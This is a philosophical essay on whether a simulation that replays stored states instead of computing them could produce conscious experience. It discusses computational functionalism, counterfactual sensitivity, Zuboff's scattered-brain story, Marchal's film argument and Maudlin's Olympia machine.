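# Computing or Replaying: Must a Simulation Derive Each State from the Last to Produce Conscious Experience?

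## What it means to compute a state rather than replay it

A computer simulates a brain in steps, using its description of the brain at one moment to work out the description for the next. It could also save these descriptions to a disk and later load them in the same order, without working anything out. If the simulated brain has conscious experiences while the computer works out its states, would experience also occur while the computer only loads them? Philosophers of mind have argued about versions of this question since the 1980s.

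The question bears most directly on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for conscious experience, whether it runs on neurons, silicon chips or clockwork. If loading stored states also produced experience, it would be hard to see what the computing had contributed. If it did not, a functionalist should be able to explain what computing adds to the sequence of states.

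### States, recordings and replays

Conscious experience here means what it is like for someone to be in pain or to see a colour. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives tickles, pains and visual experiences as the obvious examples, and adds the less sensory case of contemplating a fact. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, don't define consciousness but point to the awareness of self and surroundings that a person loses in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Either description will do for what follows.

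A state is a complete description of the simulated system at one time step. The transition function is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and any input. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places a mind and its surroundings in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once according to one simple rule. A state is then an array of numbers, one for each cell, and the transition function is the rule for updating them.

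In a computed run, the system produces each state by applying the transition function to the previous state. The recording is the stored list of states from such a run. A replay puts the recorded states back in order into the same medium or a similar one, without deriving any of them from another.

### Five cells in a ring

A small automaton shows the difference between computing a state and replaying it. It has five cells in a ring, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0.

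The first state is 00100. Cells two and four each have a 1 on one side and a 0 on the other, so both become 1. The other three cells have a 0 on both sides, so they become 0, and the next state is 01010. The rule then gives 10001, because cells one and five each have a single 1 beside them, while the middle cell has a 1 on both sides and so stays 0. Another step gives 11011. The recording consists of these four states in order, twenty digits in all.

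A replay loads the four states one at a time. If loading a state takes exactly as long as computing it, as the LessWrong post stipulates for its much larger automaton, the cells hold the same patterns for the same lengths of time in the replay as in the computed run. Someone watching only the cells could not tell the two runs apart.

Now flip the first cell of the second state by hand, so that the ring holds 11010 and not 01010.

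| Step | Computed run | Replay | Computed run with the flip | Replay with the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 |
| 2 | 01010 | 01010 | 11010 | 11010 |
| 3 | 10001 | 10001 | 11000 | 10001 |
| 4 | 11011 | 11011 | 11101 | 11011 |

The computed run continues to 11000, because that is what the rule gives for 11010. The replay shows 10001 as though nothing had happened.

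One difference between the computed run and the replay is what produced each state. In the undisturbed computed run, the third state is 10001 because the second was 01010 and the machinery applied the rule to it. In the replay, the third state is 10001 because that pattern comes third on the disk, and the 01010 that preceded it in the cells contributed nothing. The disk holds that pattern because a computer derived it before the replay began.

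The other difference concerns counterfactuals, which are statements about what a system would have done had its state or input been different. Five cells can hold 32 patterns, and the transition function gives a successor for each. The run from 00100 to 11011 uses three of those 32 transitions, but the machine that computes would also have made the correct move from any of the other 29 patterns. Philosophers call this property counterfactual sensitivity. The replay lacks it, because its next frame is the same whichever pattern the cells hold. Gidon and colleagues likewise describe a replay as a computation reduced to one fixed sequence of operations, independent of the input. The recording also ends after its fourth frame, whereas the ring, left alone, would compute 01010 as its fifth state and then cycle through the last three patterns of the table's second column for as long as it had power.

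Most accounts of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out, make this distinction. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) holds that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The ring would therefore need five separate physical parts, one for each cell, and a reliable causal transition out of each of the 32 patterns. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, likewise require the match to hold across inputs and disturbances, "not merely along a single realized run". Without such a requirement, too many systems would count as implementing computations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a rock warming in the morning sun passes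 through a series of temperatures that an observer could label 0, 1, 0, 1, but few people would say that the rock was computing. On these accounts, a replay of the ring does not implement the ring's rule, although it displays every state that the rule produced.

Concluding that a replay of a brain would lack experience requires the further premise that the missing transitions matter to experience. That premise is awkward because the machine never makes those transitions during an undisturbed run. The problem is clearer in terms of supervenience. One kind of thing supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Maudlin holds that experience supervenes on physical activity at the time, so two systems engaged in precisely the same activity over a period have the same experiences over that period, if they have any. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025),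 a classification of objections to machine consciousness, includes the objection that experience should depend on what a brain actually does, not on what it could have done in other circumstances.

Someone who accepts all this can still treat the computed run and the replay differently. The cells go through the same patterns in both, but in the computed run circuits combine the values of neighbouring cells, while in the replay a disk drive delivers bits. Because the physical activity differs, Maudlin's thesis permits a difference in experience. A critic who wants to use supervenience against functionalism therefore needs a different case, in which the activity is the same and only the counterfactuals differ.

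### The claim, and a world on film

The intuition against replays is that a simulation can produce conscious experiences only if it computes each state from the previous one, rather than playing states back from memory. A LessWrong contributor who stated the intuition this way tried to refute it with a simple counterexample.

A computer could supply a person's surroundings by replaying them from memory instead of computing what happens next. It would already hold every future state of the outside world and would feed these states to the person's brain through something like the ordinary senses. Film viewers are in roughly this position, since the reel already holds the frames they have yet to see. The person would see and hear things even though the future states of the simulated world come from memory, so the claim as stated is false.

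The obvious reply is that the brain is still computing. Whatever produces the experience happens there, and it makes no difference to the brain whether a frame comes from storage, a calculation or sunlight bouncing off a tree. This fits the definitions above, because a transition function takes the present state and an input, and the input can come from anywhere. The contributor accepted this reply and had intended the example to show that the stored frames were irrelevant.

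So the claim should be only that, to produce experience, a simulation must compute each state of the experiencer from the experiencer's previous state and any new input. The states of the surroundings can come from any source.

The ring can illustrate the correction, though nobody supposes that it experiences anything. Cells one to three stand for the experiencer, and cells four and five stand for its world. The world's cells are replayed from the recording as 00, 10, 01, 11, while the rule updates the other three cells from their own values and their stored neighbours. The ring passes through the same four states as before. If the first cell is flipped at step two, the three computed cells go to 110, as they would in a full computation. The two stored cells still go to 01, though a full computation would have given 00. Only the experiencer's part responds to the change.

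The corrected claim requires a boundary between the experiencer and the environment. In the LessWrong post on digital consciousness, mind and environment occupy a single automaton with no input or output, so playing back the automaton replays both. Nothing in the array of numbers marks the boundary between them. Most people would probably count stored signals in the optic nerve as input, but hesitate over stored activity deep in the visual cortex. Kanai and Ma leave room for theories that place the boundary outside the head. If experience depends on a whole system of brain, body and surroundings, a faithful simulation has to include the surroundings and how they respond to what the person does. On such a theory, the film is no longer merely input, and the counterexample is much weaker. It works best against people who think the brain alone is enough for experience.

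### Three questions

Disputes about replays are often confused because people are answering different questions. The three that matter follow.

Computational functionalism, as defined above, makes the right computation sufficient for consciousness, but leaves open whether something that does not compute could also be conscious for some other reason. Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness must also make some nontrivial computation necessary. Otherwise, a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, and computation would not be essential to consciousness. He seems right about what a computational theory is meant to establish, but his argument gives no independent reason to believe that computation is necessary.

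It is also unclear how strictly to apply the condition that each state be computed from the one before, because a computer can sometimes skip states. In the ring, a cell will be 1 two steps from now if exactly one of the cells two places away on either side is 1 now. (Each neighbour's next value depends partly on the cell itself, and the two contributions cancel.) A computer can use this shortcut to go from 00100 straight to 10001 without ever producing 01010. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post, raises the same issue for Hashlife, a method of running the cellular automaton known as the Game of Life that can advance whole chunks of the grid many steps without explicitly working out the steps between. It concludes that self-aware inhabitants of the grid could apparently not feel the difference, since the rules of their universe have not changed. If so, "from the previous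 state" is too narrow, and "from some earlier state" would be closer. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the rules of their universe fix the inhabitants' experience, however the computer applies them. Someone who ties experience to particular physical events could deny that there is any experience of a step the computer skipped.

**Does a replay produce an experience of its own?** On the functionalist view, the computed run from which a conscious simulation was recorded already produced an experience. A person who agrees that "there is experience in this story" may mean only that original run. This confusion shows up in the comments on *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, another LessWrong post, which asks whether reloading the stored steps of a simulated brain in pain is as bad as computing them. One commenter answers that the pain was real but happened when the computer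 first computed the states, and that loading them afterwards does not seem bad. Another is confident that computing the same states again makes the person have the experience again. The two positions are compatible because computing the states again is not a replay.

The useful comparison is between a replay and a second run. For Kanai and Ma, two physically distinct systems that both have the relevant organisation are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person. They also deny that a device that only plays back a stored history has that organisation. On this view, running a simulation twice would produce two instances of the process, and replaying it would add none. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, ask whether a living brain would have a conscious experience again if experimenters recorded every neuron's electrical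 impulses during it and later played them back into the same neurons. One commenter on the ethical puzzle suggests treating the matter as a question about what to expect. Someone who learns that a computer will load their stored states tomorrow can ask whether to expect to feel anything, and that question is harder to dismiss as a dispute over words.

A person can be quite sure that a replay lacks experience and have no idea why. The contributor who came up with the world on film ended in that position, persuaded that the brain does something like computing on demand but wanting a more exact account of what that is. Applying the transition function is the natural candidate for what a replay leaves out, but the LessWrong post on digital consciousness gives a reason for doubt. A cellular automaton's rule can be very simple and bear little resemblance to the biology that the grid simulates,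 so it would be odd if experience required that rule.

The ring suggested two other candidates, the production of each state from an earlier one and the ability to reach a different state if something changes. Ordinary machines have both, but an engineer could separate them by adding to the replay a device that compares the cells with the recording and starts applying the rule as soon as they differ. If someone flips the first cell at step two, this machine goes to 11000, as the computed run does. If nobody disturbs the cells, every state comes from the recording. If experience needs active causation, meaning that each state brings about the next during the run, the undisturbed machine lacks it, just as a plain replay does. If counterfactual sensitivity is enough, the added device supplies what a plain replay lacks, even on a run in which it never applies the rule.

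## Zuboff's scattered neurons and Marchal's film, 1981 to 1988

Two thought experiments from the 1980s, one about a living brain and the other about an artificial one, gradually replace a computation with a recording. Both start with a system that a functionalist would call conscious and swap more and more of the signals between its parts for stored ones, until no part affects any other. Anyone who believes the experience has gone by the end should be able to say which swap removed it.

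### One brain, many baths

*The Story of a Brain*, a 1981 short story by Arnold Zuboff, is about a rich young man whose body is rotting away around a healthy nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can induce any pattern of neural firings. They study paid subjects to learn which patterns go with pleasant situations, then produce those patterns in his brain. They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that brain activity determines whether a person has an experience and what it is like. On this theory, if his brain does exactly what it would do if he were looking through a hole in a frozen pond, he has the experience of looking into the pond.

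Then a drunken watchman stumbles, and his arm goes into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months. One of the scientists, Bert, suggests running a tiny wire from each severed neuron to the neuron it used to reach on the other side. A colleague called Cassander worries that a whole-brain experience may require the hemispheres to be close together. The friends have already dismissed the body and the pond as inessential, and now they are about to dismiss this closeness too. The others reply that nothing in the parts of the brain responsible for thought or speech would register the wires, and that if someone attached a mouth, the young man would say he was having fun.

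Wires fail because impulses would take slightly longer to cross the gap while the rest of the brain ran at its normal speed, which would garble the pattern. Radio has the same fault. Bert proposes fitting the cut face of each hemisphere with an "impulse cartridge", which feeds in the impulses that the other hemisphere would have sent, at the moments when they would have arrived. The scientists already know the whole pattern, so they can program the cartridges beforehand. Nothing has to cross the gap any more, and the hemispheres can sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town. Cassander points out that his friends have now given up causal connection as well as closeness, but he gets the same answer as before.

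People soon drop the other conditions too. Neither hemisphere can register when the other fires, so the two laboratories can run their halves of the pattern on different days. People keep dividing the halves, and after ten centuries each of the billions of neurons has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. By then people have returned to the correct timing, but only because everyone assumes that it matters.

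Two attendants, both called Spoilar, make arguments that undermine the project. The first has a neighbour whose bath has broken and who wants to borrow his neuron. He reasons that since neurons of the same type are interchangeable, a single neuron could fire for both of them. But then one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others of that type, and if order doesn't matter, it need fire only once. The neurons already firing in anybody's head would be enough. The other Spoilar reaches the same result while preserving the timing. Every bath has an attendant beside it whose head contains neurons of every type, with perhaps millions of each firing at any moment. One attendant's head therefore already contains neurons doing whatever the baths have to do at a given instant.

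Zuboff means to undermine the assumption that the pattern of firings is enough for experience, wherever it occurs and whatever causes it. On this assumption, the activity in ordinary heads already provides for every possible experience. Having an experience is then no evidence about the physical world, and this applies to the experiences of examining brains that led people to the neural theory. The theory therefore removes its own support unless Cassander was right about at least one of his conditions, and Zuboff doesn't say which.

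### Maudlin's answer

The change from wires to cartridges is the important one for the question of replays. What one hemisphere does still depends on what the other did a moment earlier when wires connect them, but cartridges supply the crossing impulses from a stored program, whatever the other hemisphere does.

This is only a partial replay, because neurons within each hemisphere can still make one another fire. (The story is vague here. If the friends' machine forces every neuron to fire on schedule, the connections did nothing even before the watchman came in, and a functionalist should object at the start.) Each half is like the film viewer of the previous section, whose brain computes its own states while the surroundings come from storage, except that here the surroundings are the other half of the brain. One could accept that each half has some experience of its own but deny that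 any experience belongs to the two together. As the pieces get smaller, more of what each one does depends on stored input, until each piece is a single neuron responding to its cartridge.

The same thing happens with the ring of five cells, in which each cell's next value depends only on its two neighbours. If we separate the cells and feed each one the recorded values of its neighbours, every cell will still compute its own next value correctly at every step. But nothing carries out the ring's computation any more, because no cell receives anything from another, and flipping a cell has no effect on any later state.

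Maudlin answered Zuboff in a long footnote to his 1989 paper. While neuron A connects directly to neuron B, B would not have fired if A had not. Once a cartridge drives B, B fires whatever A does. A program specifies this kind of dependence between the parts of a system, so the scattered neurons no longer carry out the brain's program, even if they fire at the right times. A computational functionalist therefore has no reason to expect experience from them, and Zuboff's story does not count against the view.

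Maudlin also questions whether the scattered neurons show the old pattern of activity. If a surgeon swaps two neurons in a brain, each must fire when the neuron it replaced used to fire for the pattern to continue. A neuron's part in the pattern therefore depends on its role, which consists of causes and effects. The neurons in the disintegrated brain have no roles. This helps to explain why the Spoilars could substitute neurons so freely, since a substitute had no role to fill.

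The footnote shows that a functionalist can stop at the cartridges without inconsistency. Maudlin remarks that the story even helps the functionalist, because requiring computational structure excludes the absurd cases that a bare list of firings allows. This doesn't settle whether the lost connections matter to experience. Maudlin himself thought that true statements about what B would have done were not enough, and that active causal connections had to count as well. He drew that lesson from Olympia, his own imaginary machine.

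The friends' two arguments against Cassander are weaker than they sound. A hemisphere would not register the change from wires to cartridges, as they say, but if the whole-brain experience had disappeared, nobody would be left to notice. The mouth's report of enjoyment mainly confirms that the scientists programmed the cartridges well, since they chose the crossing impulses to fit a man who was enjoying himself.

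A functionalist could also have avoided the cartridges by slowing the neurons. The delay in the wires garbles the pattern only because everything else runs at normal speed. Maudlin observes elsewhere in the paper that slowing a computer's clock, even to one cycle every thousand years, leaves its computation the same. If the friends could slow every neuron in proportion to the delay, ordinary signals would arrive in time however far apart the neurons were. On the computational view, then, Cassander was wrong that the neurons must be close together but right that they must be causally connected.

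### Alice and the lucky rays

Bruno Marchal, a Brussels researcher in logic and computing, came to the subject through artificial brains. According to his list of publications, the original paper, *Informatique théorique et philosophie de l'esprit*, dates from a 1988 conference in Toulouse. Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, credits him with finding the argument independently of Maudlin, whose paper came out in 1989. Marchal set out the argument in English in three posts to a mailing list in November 2008.

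Marchal begins with two premises. The first, which he calls mechanism, is that a person would survive if doctors replaced their brain with a computer that carried out the right computations. This is computational functionalism applied to one's own survival. The second, physical supervenience, is that experience depends on the physical activity of the brain or computer. He also needs the premise that a mere film has no experience, which he introduces last and argues for.

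In Marchal's *MGA 1* (2008), Alice, who has had an artificial brain since childhood, is sitting a mathematics exam when one of her brain's logic gates breaks and fails to send a signal to the next. By coincidence, a particle from an explosion a billion light years away strikes the next gate at that moment and triggers it. Marchal then supposes that 2,440 gates break, and finally all of them, with a particle arriving each time to do what the broken gate should have done. Alice passes the exam and afterwards remembers thinking that the problem was easy. Marchal holds that, given his two premises, she was not a zombie, behaving normally without any experience, while she solved it.

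Jason Resch, another member of the list, was unsure. If the gates were spread over a field, unconnected, and cosmic rays made each one fire at the right time, he did not think the field would be conscious, since each gate would be doing something trivial and nothing would combine the results. Marchal agreed about the field but said that Alice's case was different because the lucky rays repaired her gates. That is true of a ray that mends a gate and leaves it working, but not of one that sets off gate B when the broken gate A fails to. If every gate stays broken throughout the exam, all the rays are of the second kind.

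Marchal also compared Alice to a traveller whom a teleporter rebuilds from a description. The traveller could not tell whether the description came from Earth or from a random process that happened to get every detail right, so Marchal argued that luck should not matter to Alice either. But the traveller needs luck only once, because the rebuilt brain then produces each state from the one before, while Alice needs new luck for every signal. Maudlin's answer to Zuboff applies to Alice too, because gate B would fire on schedule whatever gate A did. A functionalist can accept mechanism, agree that one repaired gate changes nothing important, and still deny that Alice was conscious with all her gates broken.

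### The filmed dream

Marchal's *MGA 2* (2008) replaces cosmic luck, a weak basis for an argument, with a film. Alice is now asleep and dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom, so her brain needs almost no input and produces almost no output. Her brain consists entirely of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the connections between them.

The position of the gates in space makes no difference to the computation, so Marchal flattens the network into a single plane, where a few extra NOR gates can replace each crossing of connections. He then replaces the wires with laser beams and puts the circuit in a special fluid between two sheets of glass. When light falls on the line between two gates, the fluid triggers a laser beam along that line in the right direction. The circuit starts from a saved state, so it can run the same dream repeatedly, and according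 to mechanism, Alice has the dream each time.

Someone films the circuit during the dream. On a later run some of the gates fail, and a projector plays the film back onto the glass, exactly to scale and in time with the circuit. Its light falls where the missing beams would have been and sets off the signals that the broken gates no longer send. As more gates fail, the film supplies more of the signals, until no gate works and only the film of Alice's brain activity is left, playing on the glass. Marchal argues that if Alice kept dreaming when one gate was broken, she is still dreaming when all of them are.

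As with the ring and its replay, the patterns match but the physical activity differs. In the working circuit, one gate's light causes the next gate's response, while in the projection the projector produces both. Maudlin's version of supervenience therefore allows experience to differ between the two, and Marchal needs the stronger thesis that experience depends on the sequence of states, whatever produces it.

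He defends it by arguing that gates don't know about the gates they are attached to, and that if they did, the engineers would have copied the brain at too coarse a level. This argument repeats the old question about how the hemispheres could know, and it has the same weakness. Dominoes that a motor tips one by one on schedule look just like dominoes that knock each other over, but the two rows differ even though no domino knows it.

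Kory Heath, also writing on the list, described the gradual replacement using the Game of Life. In his example, a computer runs a grid that contains conscious creatures and saves the state of every cell at every step. On a second run, it applies the rule to half the cells and looks up the other half in the saved results. Some creature will probably then have half its brain computed and half looked up. Is it conscious? Heath found it hard to believe that full playback would produce experience, and even harder to say what happens between full computation and full playback.

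Brent Meeker thought the distinction unimportant, since neighbouring cells never physically change one another and the processor changes them in both cases. But the processor reads a cell's neighbours when it applies the rule and not when it looks the cell up, so the neighbours affect the result only in the first case. Heath's difficulty about the halfway case is real, but it isn't a reason to treat the two extremes alike. Someone can be sure that a heap of sand is a heap and a single grain is not, without knowing where the change comes.

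### A film that nobody plays

Marchal's *MGA 3* (2008) tries to show that Alice's dream cannot depend on the film. One argument is that removing unused parts makes no difference. A man whose work only ever uses 990 of his computer's thousand processors can throw away the other ten. Likewise, if certain neurons would play no part in Alice's exam, she can sit it without them and have the same experience. Cutting a hole in the screen on which the film appears changes nothing around the hole, so the missing piece was unnecessary. The hole can grow until there is no screen. The same reasoning applies to holes in the film, so Alice's dream would end up depending on the projection of an empty film.

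Marchal defended the removals in an exchange with Abram Demski. He wrote that the parts he removed were unnecessary and had no point of view, and he suspected Demski of tacitly attributing consciousness to them. Demski answered that replacing single parts with equivalent ones obviously preserves the whole, and that the problem is removing whole sections of the network. Demski seems to have the stronger argument. The ten spare processors do nothing during the man's work, whereas a patch of film supplies part of the light. Removing a patch leaves its neighbours unchanged only because patches of film never affect each other. That is a good reason to say that a film computes nothing, as Marchal concludes, but it doesn't show that someone who locates experience in the whole pattern of light must accept that an empty film would produce it too.

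His other argument is stronger. He imagines a planet where films are made for train passengers. The frames stand beside the track, each with a lamp, and the train passes them at a speed that shows its passengers 24 frames a second. Nobody has to watch the film for Alice to dream, so the train can be empty, and then the train itself seems unnecessary. The lamps seem unnecessary too. Her dream would then depend on a row of static pictures, which contradicts the premise that experience depends on physical activity.

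A critic can object to the removal of the train. In the earlier stage, the projector made a succession of events happen on the glass. A row of frames beside a track produces no such succession, and only something moving past encounters the frames one after another. If experience depends on activity, it may well depend on the events on the glass and stop when they stop. This objection saves the premise, but the critic must still explain why light on a dead circuit should produce a dream.

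Bruce Kellett, by contrast, accepted the still frames. In *The MGA revisited* (2015), a later discussion started by a member called LizR, he maintained that only the states matter to consciousness, even if they are static. Each state could itself contain any sense of time the dreamer has. This view is consistent, but it makes both computing and replaying unnecessary, because a film left in a drawer would do as well. Meeker objected in the same discussion that consciousness has to be of something. On his view, a film of Alice's brain is not conscious in this world because it does not interact with it, and a simulation would need to include a world for her to act in. That would rule out the isolated film, but not a recording of brain and world together.

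Marchal himself resolves the conflict by keeping mechanism and giving up physical supervenience. In his view, experience belongs to the computation itself, a mathematical object that exists whether or not any machine runs it. He combines this with a separate argument about a program called the universal dovetailer, which runs every possible program by taking their steps in turn. If such a program ran forever, it would produce every experience that computation can produce, and what people observed would depend on the statistics of those computations, not on the hardware. Marchal hopes to show with the film argument that the hardware is unnecessary. Matter would then not be fundamental, and physics would become a branch of computer science.

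The film argument alone does not establish that much. If it works, then mechanism, physical supervenience and the claim that films have no experience cannot all be true. As Stathis Papaioannou noted in the 2015 discussion, one can respond by rejecting computationalism, and Marchal's choice is the less common one. A more modest response is to keep the dependence of experience on physical activity but count causal relations as part of that activity.

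Bruno Marchal is closer to this last position than his conclusion about matter suggests. In 2009 he agreed that a description of a computation is not a computation, because it lacks the logical relation between the steps, but he took that relation to be immaterial. In the same exchange, Jesse Mazer proposed finding such relations in physical events by listing the events that occurred and asking which of them follow from which others, given the laws that govern the system. Mazer had Olympia in mind, but the test also separates Alice's circuit from her film. One can deduce a gate's output from its inputs using the laws of the working circuit, but for the projection one has to know what is on the film. If Mazer is right, a physical system can have the relation that Marchal requires, and one can deny that the film dreams without giving up matter.

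Marchal rejects the more familiar objection that the film would not respond correctly if something changed. Engineers could answer this objection by adding a standby device like the one at the end of the previous section, and all the light during the dream would still come from the projector.

### Standish and other universes

In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Russell Standish (2018) tries to separate the computational and physical assumptions. He imagines two programs that differ in one instruction. One combines two stored values with "or" and the other with "and". If both values are true, each program gives true and the machines pass through the same states, but they would have differed if only one value had been true. Computationalism, as Standish understands it, requires programs that agree in all such alternatives to produce the same experience, but does not settle whether programs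 that merely pass through the same states do. Physical supervenience, he says, requires the same experience whenever the states are the same.

That is the strong version of supervenience again, and it brings the film into conflict with computationalism. Standish describes the projection as physically identical to the original run "at the state level". Below that level the two differ, because a projector has replaced the gates as the source of the light.

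Standish does find a weak point in the film argument. The film exists only because the circuit once had the dream. Playing it doesn't change that dream, which would have been just as much an experience if nobody had filmed it. He concludes that the experience depends on the original computation and that a replay does not create another experience at its own time and place. This is a sensible view of replays, but by itself it doesn't answer Marchal, who asked how someone who accepts both premises can avoid concluding that the replay produces a second dream. To avoid that conclusion, Standish has to drop the rule that the same states bring the same experience wherever they occur. He accepts this for a single universe, where he thinks computationalism and physical supervenience cannot both be true.

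He thinks the existence of many universes would change this. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all possible outcomes of a quantum event occur, each in its own branch. A machine's counterparts in other branches would then meet situations that it never meets in its own. Even a machine without input would sometimes enter a different state because of noise or error. Machinery that is idle in one branch would be active in others, so two systems that differed only in such machinery would differ physically after all. Computationalism and physical supervenience could then both be true.

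Standish doesn't think this rescues matter as the foundation of what people observe. He assumes that a multiverse contains at least every possible human experience, which is the condition the dovetailer argument requires. By that argument, the underlying hardware, whatever it was, would have no influence on the physics anyone observed. So he reaches Marchal's conclusion by another route.

He also suggests that a computation may be conscious only if it receives random input from its surroundings, which would avoid the question of whether other universes exist. Alice's closed circuit would then never have dreamed. He argues that real dreams are not a counterexample, because a sleeping brain processes its own noise. But this only postpones the problem, because Marchal could add a source of noise to the circuit and film a dream that included it, and the projector would still play that film back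 exactly.

The appeal to other universes has a more basic difficulty. Maudlin's reason for supervenience was that an object with no causal influence on a system could not affect what the system experienced at the time. On the usual understanding of many worlds, another branch has no more influence on Alice than an idle machine in the next room. Standish can point to a physical difference in another branch, but he doesn't explain why it should matter to her dream. The film case doesn't need such a difference, since the projector and the working gates already differ in this universe. Other branches would matter only if every active part were the same and the systems differed only in parts that never moved.

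## Maudlin's Olympia and the replies to it, 1989 to 2018

In 1989, Maudlin imagined a machine that replays a recorded run while a vast mechanism sits idle beside it, ready to take over if anything departs from the recording. The machine counts as running a program if the idle mechanism is connected and as only a replay if it isn't, even though the moving parts move in exactly the same way in both cases.

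Maudlin called the machine Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. He builds it from an ordinary computer called Klara, a name also taken from the story.

### Three theses

The argument concerns Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a list of internal states and a tape of numbered addresses, each holding a 0 or a 1. Its machine table specifies what to write, which address to visit next and which internal state to enter, given the current internal state and the digit it reads. A state in the sense used so far therefore includes the internal state, the position on the tape and the tape's contents, and the machine table gives the transition function.

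Maudlin thinks that a computational theory of consciousness needs both a sufficiency condition and a necessity condition. The sufficiency condition is that for any kind of experience, for instance a toothache, there is a program, a tape and a sequence of internal states such that any machine has a toothache while it runs the program on that tape and goes through that sequence. The necessity condition is that nothing can have a toothache unless it can be described as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.

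His other thesis, introduced in the first section, is that experience supervenes on physical activity at the time. He supports it by pointing out that experiences have dates. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05, all of it happens then, so it is natural to think that only what Sam's brain is doing then can matter. The argument needs only a modest consequence of this thesis, that adding or removing an object with no causal contact with a system can neither start nor stop an experience.

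To show that the three theses cannot all be true, Maudlin asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" A machine that runs a program must go through the right internal states and visit and alter the right addresses. It must also be built so that it would have done the right thing if the tape had held something else. Olympia meets this last requirement with almost no extra activity, although the requirement looks by far the most demanding because the alternatives multiply. With two possible entries at each step, four steps allow sixteen sequences of readings.

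Maudlin holds that a rock on a table doesn't go from one internal state to another just because someone gives its first and second minutes there different labels. He also doesn't rely on the feeling that a mind can't be made of water and old beer cans. He finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but no more incomprehensible than how impulses in neurons do.

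### Building Olympia

Klara can be any computer that runs the program. Maudlin pictures it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling the trough or opening its drain.

The troughs can stand in any order, as long as Klara has a map of where each address is. One address can also be in two places, since two troughs joined by a pipe fill and empty together. A builder who knows in advance how a run will go can therefore line up the troughs in the order Klara will visit them, from T0 to TN. If the run returns to an address, the builder adds another trough at that point in the line and pipes it to the earlier one. Klara's reading head now moves steadily from left to right, even if computing each move takes a lot of clockwork.

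Maudlin illustrates this with a stretch of four troughs, so N is 3. T3 is the same address as T0. Klara empties T0, leaves T1 alone, fills T2 and then fills T3.

A much simpler device, an armature with a running hose that moves along the row, can change the water levels in the same way. The builder attaches a rod to the drain plug of each trough that needs emptying, for the arm to knock, and places a barrier to deflect the hose from each trough that should receive no water. If T1 is full, the run goes as follows.

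| Trough | Water on arrival | What the armature does | Water on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | full | knocks the rod and drains the trough | empty |
| T1 | full | passes by, with a barrier deflecting the hose | full |
| T2 | empty | fills the trough | full |
| T3 (same address as T0) | empty | fills the trough | full |

The armature alone is a replay. Its recording consists of the rods and barriers, which the builder put in place because of what Klara did at each trough. If someone fills T2 beforehand, the hose squirts water into a full trough and the arm moves on, although Klara might have done something quite different. Maudlin compares this to computing a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. (He adds in a footnote that this isn't strictly true where the armature leaves a trough alone, but a rod or an open barrier at every trough would make it so.)

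This recording leaves out more than the ones in the earlier cases. It keeps what happened on the tape but nothing of Klara's clockwork, whose internal states have become positions of an arm. This is compatible with the machine table, in which an internal state is an item on a list, with no parts of its own. Chalmers's conditions on implementation are stricter because they require a physical part for each component of a state.

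To make the armature sensitive to the tape, Maudlin adds a float at each trough. A latch holds each float at the height the water will have when the armature arrives, so the floats at T0 and T1 are up and those at T2 and T3 are down. T3 needs its latch because it shares its water with T0, which is full at the start, so an unlatched float would rise at once. By the time the armature reaches T3, it has drained that water. The armature opens each latch as it arrives, the float stays where it is, and the latch closes before the armature changes the water.

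Finally, he brings in N + 2 copies of Klara, which makes five here. A piece of wood between the gears freezes each copy in one internal state. The copy at T0 has its reading head in that trough and is frozen in S0, the state in which the run begins. Three more are frozen in S1, S2 and S3 at the other troughs. A chain runs from each float to the piece of wood in the corresponding copy. The fifth copy, frozen in S4, starts when the armature completes its trip and continues the program from there. Another chain stops the armature as soon as any copy starts.

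If T2 is full when the armature reaches it, the latch opens, the float rises, and the chain pulls the wood out of the copy waiting in S2. The armature stops, and the copy carries on exactly as Klara would have with that trough full. If every trough holds what the builder expected, no float moves, the chains stay slack, and no copy of Klara does anything during the run.

This is a fully worked-out version of the replay with a standby device from the end of the first section. Maudlin turns it into a computer by defining Olympia as being in internal state S2 if a running copy of Klara is in S2 or if the armature is passing T2. By this definition, Olympia goes through the correct internal states whatever the tape holds, and Maudlin thinks being programmed is nothing more than having such dispositions. The definition counts an arm above a trough and a particular arrangement of gears as the same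 state, though they have nothing physical in common. A computationalist may well find this contrived, but must then say what an internal state needs besides the right place in the machine table.

### Blocks, chains and pinballs

If the run produces a toothache, the sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache. The only activity during the run is the armature moving along the troughs, with its water and latches. By supervenience, removing the idle copies of Klara would not change the toothache. But then the bare armature would also have a toothache, which contradicts the necessity condition because the armature performs no nontrivial computation.

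Maudlin also gives two versions in which almost nothing changes, since someone might suspect that removing clockwork the size of five solar systems is bound to disturb something. In his argument by addition, the copies all stay, but someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each one, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out the wood, the gears would close on the metal and jam, so the copies can no longer take over. On the computational theory, this is enough to prevent the toothache.

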